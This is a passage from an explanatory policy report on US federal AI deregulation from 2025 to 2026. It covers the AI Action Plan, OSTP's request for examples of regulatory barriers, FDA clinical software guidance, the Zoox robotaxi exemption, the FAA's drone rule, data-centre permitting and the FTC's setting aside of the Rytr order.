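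Trump defined "regulation" to include guidance documents, memoranda and policy statements. This makes the ten-for-one repeal target easier to reach, because an agency can withdraw ten old memoranda much faster than it can repeal ten rules. It also discourages new guidance, which developers often need when the law is unclear. An agency that wants to explain how medical device law applies to a continuously updated program may first have to find ten existing regulations to repeal, unless OMB exempts the guidance because it costs companies little.

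### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, Trump's advisers published the plan he had asked for. The White House (2025) had announced that April that OSTP had collected more than 10,000 public comments as they prepared it. The plan is a non-binding 28-page strategy document. In *President Trump's AI Action Plan*, a law firm's analysis, Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) point out that the plan only recommends actions for agencies to consider.

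The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) lists its deregulatory instructions under the heading "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". The wording below comes from the copy archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies.

| Lead agency | Subject | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OSTP | Federal regulations that businesses and the public say hinder AI | Ask for examples, then "work with relevant Federal agencies to take appropriate action" |
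| OMB | Regulations, guidance, policy statements and other agency documents | "identify, revise, or repeal" those that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment" |
| OMB | Federal funding for AI projects in the states | Take account of each state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding money, and give less where state rules may make the funding less effective |
| Federal Communications Commission | State AI regulations | Evaluate whether they interfere with the commission's work under the Communications Act of 1934 |
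| None named | FTC investigations begun under Biden | Ensure that they do not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation" |
| None named | The FTC's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions | "seek to modify or set-aside any that unduly burden AI innovation" |

OMB's task is much wider than the January review because it covers every agency and documents of any age. But the plan sets no deadline for any of these actions and gives no test for when a burden is "undue" or a hindrance "unnecessary". Trump's 2019 order did set deadlines, though most agencies appear to have missed them.

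The instruction on past FTC orders differs in kind from the others because setting aside a consent decree relieves one company of duties that followed from its own alleged misconduct. A consent decree is a settlement in which a company accepts legal duties, usually after the agency has accused it of breaking the law. Repealing a rule, by contrast, relieves everyone the rule covers, including companies that always obeyed it.

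The plan attributes slow adoption of AI in fields such as healthcare only partly to complex regulation. It also cites distrust or poor understanding of the technology and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. Removing rules addresses the complexity but does not supply the missing standards, and it could increase distrust if the rules were what reassured patients.

### OSTP's request for examples

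The Office of Science and Technology Policy carried out its part of the plan with its request of 26 September 2025. It gave people until 27 October to answer any of six questions:

1. Which AI activities do federal laws or policies hold back, and what would become possible without the barrier?
2. Which statutes, regulations or policies are responsible? (OSTP asked for exact legal citations.)
3. Which waivers, exemptions and experimental powers do agencies have but seldom use?
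4. Where a legal regime cannot accommodate AI, what changes would make AI lawful and still serve the regime's purpose?
5. Where the law is unclear, what kind of clarification would help most?
6. Do organisational problems affect how agencies use the law, and what could the government do about them?

OSTP organized the request around the five kinds of barrier it had described and included a question matching each remedy it suggested. It did not promise to reply to individual submissions or act on them.

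Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025) reports that OSTP received "hundreds of comments". That is far fewer than for the Action Plan, perhaps because OSTP asked for technical detail instead of general priorities.

### Which rules respondents named

The most detailed list came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, in its *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The letter lists more barriers than the 13 that federal agencies had publicly identified in response to M-21-06. The table gives a selection.

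| Law or rule | The Chamber's complaint | What it proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 21 C.F.R. Part 11, on electronic records and signatures in medicine | It dates from the late 1990s, and enforcement is inconsistent | Repeal outdated parts and revise the rest |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act, 15 U.S.C. § 1691 | Lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, which complex models cannot easily supply | A "safe harbor" for lenders that govern their models well |
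| Federal Reserve letter SR 11-7 and related guidance under 12 U.S.C. §§ 1818 and 1831p-1 | Banks must document low-risk models as thoroughly as risky ones | Exemptions for low-risk models |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, 15 U.S.C. §§ 6801–6809 | Privacy limits make it hard to train models on bank customers' data | Clearer rules on anonymised data, and exceptions for preventing fraud |
| Bank Secrecy Act, 31 U.S.C. § 5318(g), and 12 C.F.R. § 21.11 | People must review and file reports of suspicious transactions | Controlled use of automated decisions, or pilot programmes |
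| 18 U.S.C. §§ 2258A and 2258E, on child sexual abuse material | The law may stop testers from checking whether a model will produce such material | A narrow exemption for safety testing |
| 37 C.F.R. § 1.56, on disclosure by patent applicants | Applicants may be unable to trace the sources behind AI output | A review of the duty to disclose |
| 21 C.F.R. § 208.24, on medication guides | Patients must receive the guides on paper | Electronic distribution |

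These items vary a lot in how much they concern AI. The exemption for safety testers would remove an obstacle to making models safer. The rule on paper medication guides would be just as inconvenient without AI, and it seems to be an older complaint that the Chamber took the opportunity to include. The Chamber wrote that regulations require human review of suspicious transactions, and then that no regulation clearly permits or prohibits full automation. If the second statement is right, banks need clearer guidance, but not necessarily a repeal.

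Credit is the hardest case. A lender that must explain each refusal cannot easily use a model whose decisions nobody can explain, even if the model predicts defaults better. But a rejected applicant needs the explanation to correct a mistake in the records or to recognise unlawful discrimination. The Chamber said its safe harbor would still meet the law's aims, but that depends on what the lender must tell the applicant, which the Chamber did not specify. Congress wrote the duty to give reasons into the statute, so an agency could clarify how lenders may satisfy it but could not abolish it.

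Nine months after Trump ordered his review, the Chamber also listed five AI documents from the Biden years that it believed were still in effect or of uncertain status. They included NIST's framework for managing AI risk and the Labor Department's advice on AI and workers' well-being, which the department had taken off its website without saying whether it had withdrawn it. NIST published its framework in January 2023, and the Chamber dates another item, a set of voluntary company commitments, to September 2023. The review did not cover these two because they precede Biden's order, which makes the list weaker evidence that the review was neglected.

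Some of the Chamber's requests would require more government. It wrote that many agencies lack the expertise and staff to evaluate AI systems promptly, and asked for more investment in them. It complained that software suppliers wait 8 to 12 months for the Defense Department's security approval. It also said that agencies rarely use their powers to grant waivers for AI. OSTP had asked for citations of such powers, but the Chamber gave none in that part of its letter.

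Americans for Prosperity (2025), a conservative advocacy group, cited no federal rule for repeal. It discussed only one, Biden's export controls on advanced AI chips, which the Commerce Department had withdrawn in May 2025. The group was mainly concerned about the states, where legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills, and it asked for a federal moratorium on new AI regulations until a national framework existed. The Chamber's letter also put state laws first. OSTP had asked only about federal barriers, so this emphasis suggests that both groups worried at least as much about future state laws as about existing federal rules.

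Other industry replies reported by Axios were more specific. The American Hospital Association wanted the federal medical privacy law, HIPAA, to override more state law. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, wanted the government to drop Biden's voluntary commitments because of their vague terms on matters such as bias. It argued that the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act already prohibit discrimination using AI.

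The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a research group, argued that existing statutes already address most harms from AI. It added that premature rules can prohibit useful products while missing the actual harm, and that compliance costs keep small firms out of the market. A $500,000 legal review would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $5 million, but 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $5 billion.

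If AI needs no new rules because of existing civil rights statutes, the government has to keep those statutes strong. Not all supporters of the argument accepted this. The Chamber argued that discrimination claims about AI should generally require proof of intent, not just evidence that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage, known as disparate impact. Under that standard, a lender whose model refused far more Black applicants than equally creditworthy white ones would escape liability unless somebody could show that the lender meant to discriminate. The Chamber reasoned that statistical gaps can have innocent causes and that fear of lawsuits deters companies from using accurate models. But its proposal would weaken the protection NetChoice relied on.

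Axios reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned OSTP against treating civil rights laws as a "regulatory mismatch", one of the office's categories, and asked for mandatory independent audits of high-risk systems in areas such as housing, lending and employment.

Several respondents used the request to ask for safeguards. Khosla, Fisher and Randolph (2025) summarise three such replies in *OSTP's Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI*. The Association for Computing Machinery warned of scams, deepfake pornography and wrongful arrests, and proposed tiered, enforceable rules. The American Council on Education wanted human oversight of administrative processes and strong privacy protection. A coalition of civil rights groups called for fairness, transparency and accountability in housing and lending, to prevent "algorithmic redlining", the use of software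 to deny services to minority neighbourhoods. The summary mentions no federal rule that any of the three wanted removed.

### Did OSTP ask the wrong question?

Khosla and co-authors at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, called OSTP's request "precisely the wrong question". They argue that Congress created the office in 1976 to give the president sound scientific advice, and that it should not gather material for a conclusion it has already reached. They cite a Gallup poll in which 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. They want OSTP to withdraw the request and ask how the law needs to change to deal with AI's risks.

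EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, also asked for a withdrawal. It accepted that legislators wrote many of the relevant laws without thinking of AI, but unlike OSTP, it concluded that people need fuller protection. It added that repeal would punish companies that had spent money on obeying the law and reward those that took shortcuts. This is a reasonable objection to forgiving past violations. It is less convincing as an objection to changing rules for the future, because every repeal, even of a useless rule, wastes some earlier spending on compliance.

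OSTP's own text is evidence against part of the criticism. The office rejected "complete de-regulation" and said it was especially interested in rules that serve "important purposes" but rest on assumptions that do not fit AI. In its fourth question it asked for changes that preserve "regulatory objectives", and in its fifth it invited proposals for new guidance and standards. Someone who wanted to keep the purpose of every existing rule could have answered all six questions. A poll showing general support for safety rules is also weak evidence of whether a particular rule on electronic signatures still makes anyone safer.

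The complaint that the request was one-sided still holds. OSTP asked what each rule prevents AI developers from doing, but not what harm the rule prevents or where the law leaves people unprotected. A list compiled from the answers would detail the rules' burdens but include their benefits only where respondents volunteered them. OMB took a more balanced approach in 2020, when its template for agency plans asked for both barriers and planned regulation. This also weakens the claim by Khosla and colleagues that OSTP was breaking with a long tradition, because the first Trump administration had already asked agencies about barriers.

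### What followed

About a year after the comment deadline, OSTP appears to have published no report on the comments, no list of barriers and no timetable for agencies to remove them. In July 2026 its director, Michael Kratsios, released "Science: A New Golden Age", which recommends fewer regulatory barriers, according to the news agency ANI's *White House Science Report* (2026). Kratsios's report covers American science as a whole, including research funding and technical education, and there is no sign that he meant it as a response to the comments on AI.

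Trump also did not follow the request with an order aimed at the rules people had named. As of October 2026, the four latest executive orders listed on the government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, concerned childhood cancer, scientific research, state AI laws and the security of advanced models. Individual agencies loosened some rules during this period, but they did so under their own programmes and not from a published list.

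Reviews of the Action Plan's first year found a lot of activity, but most of it was in areas other than removing rules. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* counts 103 recommendations and finds progress on a majority of them, with practical results still to come in infrastructure, energy, procurement and exports. Progress is a low bar, because an agency can make progress on a recommendation to repeal rules without repealing any.

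GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* describes six of the most significant initiatives: a national programme of AI research, an AI testing platform for federal agencies, an export programme, a military AI platform with more than 1.5 million active users, an expanded network for exchanging health records, and faster permits for data centres. Only the faster permits involve removing regulatory barriers, and they concern the construction of data centres more than the use of AI. New programmes are easier to start because a department can launch a software platform with its existing budget and powers, while repealing a rule is a long process.

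By then the government was also paying more attention to the dangers of AI. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, report that the White House's handling of security vulnerabilities had departed from the plan and created uncertainty in the market. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force" was given 120 days in early October 2026 to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, and its brief included preventing overregulation. Curi (2026) writes in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that its members first have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Their report is due around the end of January 2027.

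## Which rules on medicine, vehicles, drones and data centres have been loosened?

Federal agencies have loosened rules on AI most readily where they could act without writing new rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced its guidance on medical software, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) exempted one company's robotaxi from parts of eight safety standards. Rule changes have been slower, and the main ones, on health records, car design and drones, were unfinished at the dates below.

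| Area | Change | Instrument | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Software may give a clinician a single recommendation without device regulation | Guidance and forbearance | Final, 6 January 2026 |
| Medicine | Less oversight of wellness products that measure the body | Guidance | Final, 6 January 2026 |
| Medicine | Developers may get planned model updates approved in advance | Statute and guidance | Final, December 2024 |
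| Medicine | No more "model cards" for AI in certified health records | Rule | Proposed, 22 December 2025 |
| Vehicles | Zoox may charge for rides in a car without pedals | Temporary exemption | In force, 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 |
| Vehicles | Robotaxis need no brake pedal | Rule | Proposed, June 2026 |
| Drones | Routine flights beyond the operator's sight | Rule | Under White House review on 3 December 2026 |
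| Data centres | Faster federal permits and use of federal land | Executive order and agency action | Order signed 23 July 2025 |

### Medicine: when is software a device?

FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Unless the risk is low, the maker usually needs FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. In 2016 Congress took some software that advises clinicians out of the definition, through section 3060(a) of the 21st Century Cures Act, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

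1. It does not process or analyse a medical image or a signal from a diagnostic instrument.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The third condition became contentious because, in 2022 guidance, FDA took "recommendations" to mean a list of options, so a program that named one treatment counted as a device even if only one treatment made sense. According to the law firm Covington (2026), critics including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee argued that the statute contained no such limit and that FDA was holding back useful products.

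FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026. The agency no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) points out that FDA did not define "clinically appropriate". The change is final, but FDA has only chosen not to enforce the requirements and has not reinterpreted the statute.

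Two FDA examples illustrate which software is now regulated as a medical device. A program may predict a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results without being regulated as a device. It becomes one if the developer adds unvalidated inputs or has it predict an imminent event, according to AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. In the other example, quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, software may use a radiologist's written findings to draft a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, which a professional then reviews and finalises. This is closer to what language models do. A program that reads the scan itself is still a device. Programs that issue time-critical directives or obscure their logic are generally devices too, according to the National Law Review's summary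 of the guidance.

The remaining protection therefore depends on how well clinicians check the software's suggestions. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion, a habit known as automation bias, and a single answer gives them less to compare than a list does. But adding inferior options to make a list would not have made anyone safer. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, which seems right, since Congress's four conditions still apply and the most dangerous uses remain under review.

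FDA issued its wellness guidance on the same day. The agency does not intend to focus its oversight on wellness products that measure values such as blood glucose, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The old boundary between wellness products and medical devices obstructed makers of watches and rings, whose sensors and software can estimate such values but who did not want to sell medical devices. The risk is that a diabetic treats a wellness reading as a medical one. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* finds the two documents clearer than their predecessors but says it is still unclear how much validation is enough. A day later, FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports.

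A significant change to an AI program that FDA still regulates as a medical device normally requires a new submission, which delays the update. In December 2022 Congress allowed FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and FDA finalised guidance on such plans for AI two years later. In the plan, the developer describes each intended change, the tests the new version must pass, and the risks.

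Suppose a company has approval for a program that finds tumours in scans from two types of scanner. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model for a third type if the new version still finds 95% of tumours in a fixed set of test images. If the new version finds only 93%, the company cannot release it under the plan. Unlike the January guidance, such plans remove the delay but keep the review. They also predate Trump's second term.

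### The proposal to drop model cards

Hospitals get many AI tools through their electronic health record software. The health department runs a voluntary certification programme for such software, and certified products qualify for federal incentives. A 2023 Biden administration rule requires developers of certified products to supply "model cards" with information about the predictive tools that come with them. The cards are meant to show healthcare organisations how developers built, trained and validated a tool, as Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* explains.

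On 22 December 2025, the department's technology office, ASTP/ONC, proposed ending the model card requirement (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2025). The proposal would also remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. ASTP/ONC estimates that these changes would save developers more than 1.4 million hours of compliance work in the first year, or up to 4,000 hours each on average. The estimate covers the whole package, so it gives little indication of how many hours the model cards take.

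According to the law firm Reed Smith, the office says that the cards have not been shown to be clinically useful and that abolishing the requirement is consistent with the White House's policy on AI. The first reason would be stronger if hospitals had had longer to use the cards. The requirement took effect at the beginning of 2025, according to Healthcare Dive, and the office proposed to abolish it within a year. Another law firm, Nelson Mullins (2025), points out that the cards were narrow in scope but among the few federal transparency requirements for AI in healthcare.

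ASTP/ONC still listed the change as a proposed rule in August 2026, and Drummond Group, which certifies such software, advises developers not to remove anything yet. If the office finalises the rule, the loss of information about which patients a model was trained on will matter more because of FDA's action in January. FDA exempts software on the assumption that clinicians can judge its advice, which is harder for a hospital to do without that information.

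### Vehicles: standards written for a driver

American manufacturers certify their own cars. NHTSA does not approve a model before sale, but a company may not sell one that violates any applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard. NHTSA wrote most of these standards decades ago, and they assume a human driver.

Federal motor vehicle safety standards regulate the vehicle, not the driver, so they have never stopped a company from running an ordinary car without a driver. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, uses cars with conventional controls and has not needed an exemption (Quartz, 2026). The standards are a barrier for companies that want to leave those controls out. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, argues that exemptions are an appropriate way to accommodate such designs if the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration administers them properly.

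NHTSA can grant one kind of permission for research and demonstrations and another, under Part 555 of its regulations, for commercial use. To get a Part 555 exemption, a manufacturer must show that it meets one of four statutory grounds and that the exemption would serve the public interest. Congress capped exemptions based on safety or new technology at 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any 12-month period. Only Congress can raise that cap, though NHTSA can process applications faster.

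In April 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a framework for automated vehicles that aimed to put safety first, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers and enable commercial deployment. NHTSA then opened its demonstration programme, previously limited to imported vehicles, to those built in the United States. On 30 July 2026 the agency announced further steps in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, including updated guidance on exemptions and an interim final rule that lets manufacturers seek commercial exemptions for vehicles they have already built. An interim final rule takes effect before public comment.

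### A worked case: the Zoox robotaxi

Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, makes a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The clearest obstacle was Standard No. 135 on brakes, which requires a brake pedal. Zoox could not comply because it had designed the car never to have a human driver, according to NHTSA's request for comments in the Federal Register (2026). Other standards at issue cover wipers, defrosters and mirrors, which help a driver see out. None of the eight standards is about steering, although news reports mostly described the case as being about the missing steering wheel.

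Zoox did not seek permission at first, and in 2022 it certified that its car met every standard. NHTSA opened an investigation because published pictures suggested the car did not. The agency's inspectors found "multiple noncompliances", InsideEVs reports. Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith on a reasonable reading of the standards, but it asked for permission to demonstrate the vehicles. NHTSA granted this in August 2025 and closed the investigation. Zoox could carry passengers but not charge them, and NHTSA required separate permission for each additional vehicle.

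On 22 August 2025, Zoox applied for the commercial exemption. It argued that the standards prevented it from selling a car at least as safe overall as one that complied, which is one of the four statutory grounds. NHTSA announced the application in September, asked Zoox for more information, and took public comments from 11 March to 10 April 2026. On 29 July, it granted the exemption, which allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Amazon hopes eventually to build up to 10,000 a year.

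NHTSA's comparison was narrower than "as safe overall" suggests. In the grant, quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), the agency wrote that "there are no performance requirements" for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver. It added that it had no authority to demand higher safety performance when deciding on an exemption. It could check whether the car stops in as short a distance as one with a brake pedal, but no federal standard covered whether the software brakes at the right moment.

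NHTSA set conditions on the driving instead. It will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can update and expand as Zoox's technology matures (NHTSA, 2026). A Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026), lists further conditions. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, keep its remote operators in the United States and publish maps of where it operates. It may not sell the cars to the public, and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption.

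Even with federal permission, Zoox needed permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Public Utilities Commission to charge fares in the state, according to InsideEVs. It still got further than Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that sought an exemption for a similar shuttle but closed without receiving one.

### Did NHTSA have enough evidence?

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had not provided detailed evidence that its cars could drive safely on public roads. The group's general counsel, Peter Kurdock, said there was "no data behind the promises", according to *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Associated Press, 2026). NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, replied that the car's systems exceed the performance required of a compliant vehicle, and that the agency responds quickly to unsafe behaviour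 with investigations and recalls.

These positions are compatible because Morrison was talking mainly about the hardware and Kurdock about the driving, for which NHTSA had no standard. The agency instead monitors the cars in use and intervenes when problems appear, which works only if they appear before they seriously hurt someone.

In July 2026, shortly before the grant, Morrison sent developers a letter telling them to fix "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. After the letter, Zoox recalled all 105 of its cars for a software update because they might not detect heavy smoke. Robotaxis across the industry have driven around stopped school buses, entered construction zones and halted on flooded roads.

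These incidents are hard to compare with human driving. Most companies do not report how many miles their automated vehicles drive, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. Without that figure, readers cannot calculate crash rates. Companies also report minor incidents that human drivers would not, which makes robotaxis look worse. The institute found that Waymo's cars were much safer than human drivers, according to a Claims Journal headline from the same month, but that result does not show whether Zoox's are, because Zoox uses a different vehicle and software.

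NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting rules in June 2025 but kept the basic duty to report, which it had created in 2021. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes, up from one. They no longer have to report a crash involving a driver-assistance system just because the car was towed away. The changes reduce paperwork but don't add the mileage data missing from the reports.

### From exemptions to permanent standards

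NHTSA also wants to amend the standards so that companies like Zoox need no exemption. By 30 July 2026 it had proposed changes to three of the eight standards in the Zoox case, those on brakes, wipers and defrosters. It had announced plans to change four more, on lights, mirrors and occupant protection. The eighth, on window glass, was not on its list. None of these changes was final.

Amending the standards would also take away some of NHTSA's leverage, because the mapping and reporting conditions are attached to Zoox's exemption, and a new car that met the amended standards would not need an exemption. NHTSA would keep its general powers to investigate and order recalls, and by then it might have a standard for how automated vehicles drive. It is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to help develop one, and Morrison expects the first such standards by the end of Trump's term in January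 2029. But Zoox's exemption expires in July 2028, so there could be a period with neither the exemption's conditions nor a driving standard.

Tesla is building the Cybercab without a steering wheel or pedals and has not applied for an exemption. A former industry executive told Axios that the Zoox decision helps Tesla self-certify the car, because NHTSA confirmed that compliance does not depend on how well the software drives. But InsideEVs writes that Tesla would need an approval like Zoox's. InsideEVs is probably right, since Zoox's attempt at self-certification ended in an investigation, but Tesla may not need approval if it can satisfy the brake standard some other way or once NHTSA finishes amending that standard.

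### Drones: flying out of sight

Since 2016, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule known as Part 107 has required operators of most commercial drones to keep them in sight. Even a drone that can navigate and avoid obstacles by itself needs a person, or a chain of observers, watching it. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* points out that the area to inspect after a disaster may stretch for dozens of miles.

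Drone operators can apply for a waiver to fly beyond their own sight if they show how they will detect and avoid other aircraft. The FAA had approved more than 1,000 of these waivers by December 2025, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. On 7 August 2025, the FAA published a proposal, called Part 108, to make such flights routine. It covers drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) with their load and fly up to 400 feet above the ground, according to Roberson, Inman and Yepez's *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (2025). Operators could not fly over open-air assemblies, and other limits would depend on how many people live below, according to PRIA's *FAA Considers Letting Drones Fly Beyond Their Operators’ Sight*.

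The main dispute is over which aircraft must give way. Small drones must currently yield to all other aircraft, but the FAA has proposed that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically should yield to drones in some circumstances. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, for busy controlled airspace and for the most densely populated areas.

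Pilots object because most of the FAA's waivers rely on ADS-B, a system that cannot detect every aircraft. Many aircraft carry an ADS-B Out transmitter, which broadcasts their position at least once a second, and a drone with a receiver can steer clear of them. But gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters are not required to carry one, and they fly low. Cameras, microphones and ground radar can detect aircraft without a transmitter, although extra equipment adds weight. Drones generally may not broadcast on ADS-B themselves, because so many of them could overload its frequencies.

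A crop duster without a transmitter and a drone with only a receiver cannot detect each other electronically. Under the proposal, the crop duster's pilot might have to spot the drone and yield, although people GAO interviewed said that small drones are especially hard to see. The FAA defends the proposal by saying that Part 108 would also require drones to detect and avoid other aircraft. How much that helps depends on whether the requirement covers aircraft that do not broadcast their position.

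*The Great Drone Debate* (Daleo, 2026) reports that crewed-aviation groups have criticised the right-of-way clause and that some drone companies share their doubts about parts of the rule. The FAA responded in January 2026 by reopening comments on right of way and on devices that make aircraft electronically visible. In February, GAO recommended that the FAA set out clear roles and technical milestones for two-way communication between drones and other aircraft, and the Transportation Department agreed.

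The rule has missed several deadlines. Congress wanted a proposal by September 2024, and Trump wanted a final rule by 1 February 2026. DroneXL (2026) attributes the second delay to the right-of-way dispute rather than bureaucratic slowness, which is consistent with the subjects FAA chose for its extra comment period. FAA sent a final text to OIRA on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026). OIRA still had it on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline for the final rule. Operators need a waiver or exemption until the final rule takes effect.

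### Data centres: faster permits, local vetoes

Rules on building data centres matter to AI because large models need a lot of computing power. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of its major actions, such as granting a permit or funding a project. A full study can take years, although Congress set a general limit of two years in 2023. An agency can skip the study for a *categorical exclusion*, a type of action that normally has no significant environmental effect.

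Trump's Executive Order 14318 of 23 July 2025 applies mainly to data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to the power lines and other equipment that serve them. It told agencies to identify existing exclusions from environmental review that other agencies could adopt, and to work with the White House on new ones. It also told them to presume that federal funding below half of a project's cost does not by itself trigger a review. For example, $900 million in federal loans for a $2 billion data centre, or 45% of the cost, would not normally trigger one, but a federal permit to fill a wetland still could.

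The Army Corps of Engineers issues general permits that allow builders to cause small wetland losses without applying for an individual permit. In January 2026 it added data centres to the examples of commercial building covered by one of these permits, which limits losses to half an acre. The Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act still apply.

Trump's order also opened federal land to data centres. The day after he signed it, the Department of Energy named four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Biden had also offered federal land in a January 2025 order, but he expected developers to supply enough clean power to match their use. Trump revoked that order.

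Most data centres stand on private land, where the federal government may have little to approve. Developers need zoning permission from a town or county, and state regulators often decide who pays for new power lines. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), and opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Faster federal permits do not address the complaint about bills, and excluding data centres from federal review may leave residents with less information about water use and air pollution.

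## How have consumer, financial and civil-rights agencies changed course?

The FTC, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) have few AI rules to repeal. They mostly enforce general laws against deception, conflicts of interest and discrimination. They can still deregulate by withdrawing guidance, dropping proposed rules, setting aside old settlements or bringing fewer cases.

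None of these steps changes a statute, so hiring software that discriminated unlawfully remained illegal after the EEOC took down its advice on algorithms. But employers then had less official advice on how to comply and less reason to fear a federal case.

| Date | Agency | Action | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January 2025 | EEOC | Took down its advice on algorithms in hiring | Employment discrimination statutes |
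| 23 April 2025 | All agencies | Trump ordered them to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority | The statutes, and private lawsuits under some of them |
| 12 May 2025 | CFPB | Withdrew 67 guidance documents, including one on algorithmic scores for workers | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
| 12 June 2025 | SEC | Withdrew its proposal on predictive data analytics | Brokers' and advisers' general duties to clients |
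| 22 December 2025 | FTC | Set aside its settlement with Rytr | FTC Act and a 2024 rule on fake reviews |

### The Rytr case

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant, and one of its features wrote customer reviews. Truth in Advertising (2024), a campaign group, pointed out that users could type in just a product name and the software would make up the details of their experience.

The FTC published its complaint against Rytr in September 2024 as part of a sweep against five companies, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. It alleged that one subscriber had generated more than 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services, and that another had generated thousands for a business whose name matched the subscriber's email address. The commission concluded that the review-generating feature had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use".

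The FTC accused Rytr of breaking the FTC Act in two ways. First, it said Rytr had given others the means to deceive consumers, which makes a company itself liable under a theory called *means and instrumentalities*. Second, it called the feature *unfair*. A practice is unfair under the Act if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

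Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service for generating reviews. The ban was to last 20 years, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The commission approved the settlement on 16 December 2024 over the dissents of two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak.

A year later Ferguson was chairman. He and Mark Meador were the only members left on the five-seat commission, and both were Republicans, as Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports. They set the settlement aside with Rytr's consent, in what Inside Privacy describes as the FTC's first action to carry out the AI Action Plan, which had called for a review of past enforcement. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they listed three situations in which the means and instrumentalities theory can apply, and argued that Rytr's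 case fitted none of them:

- *The supplier creates deceptive marketing material.* The complaint alleged only that Rytr's customers might have done so, and did not identify a single false review that anyone had used.
- *The product is inherently deceptive.* The complaint acknowledged an honest use, which was to produce a first draft for the customer to edit.
- *The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will break the law.* The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any unlawful use, or that anyone had published the reviews.

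They rejected the unfairness claim on similar grounds. They found that the complaint did not show the feature was likely to injure consumers and contained no evidence that the feature lacked legitimate uses.

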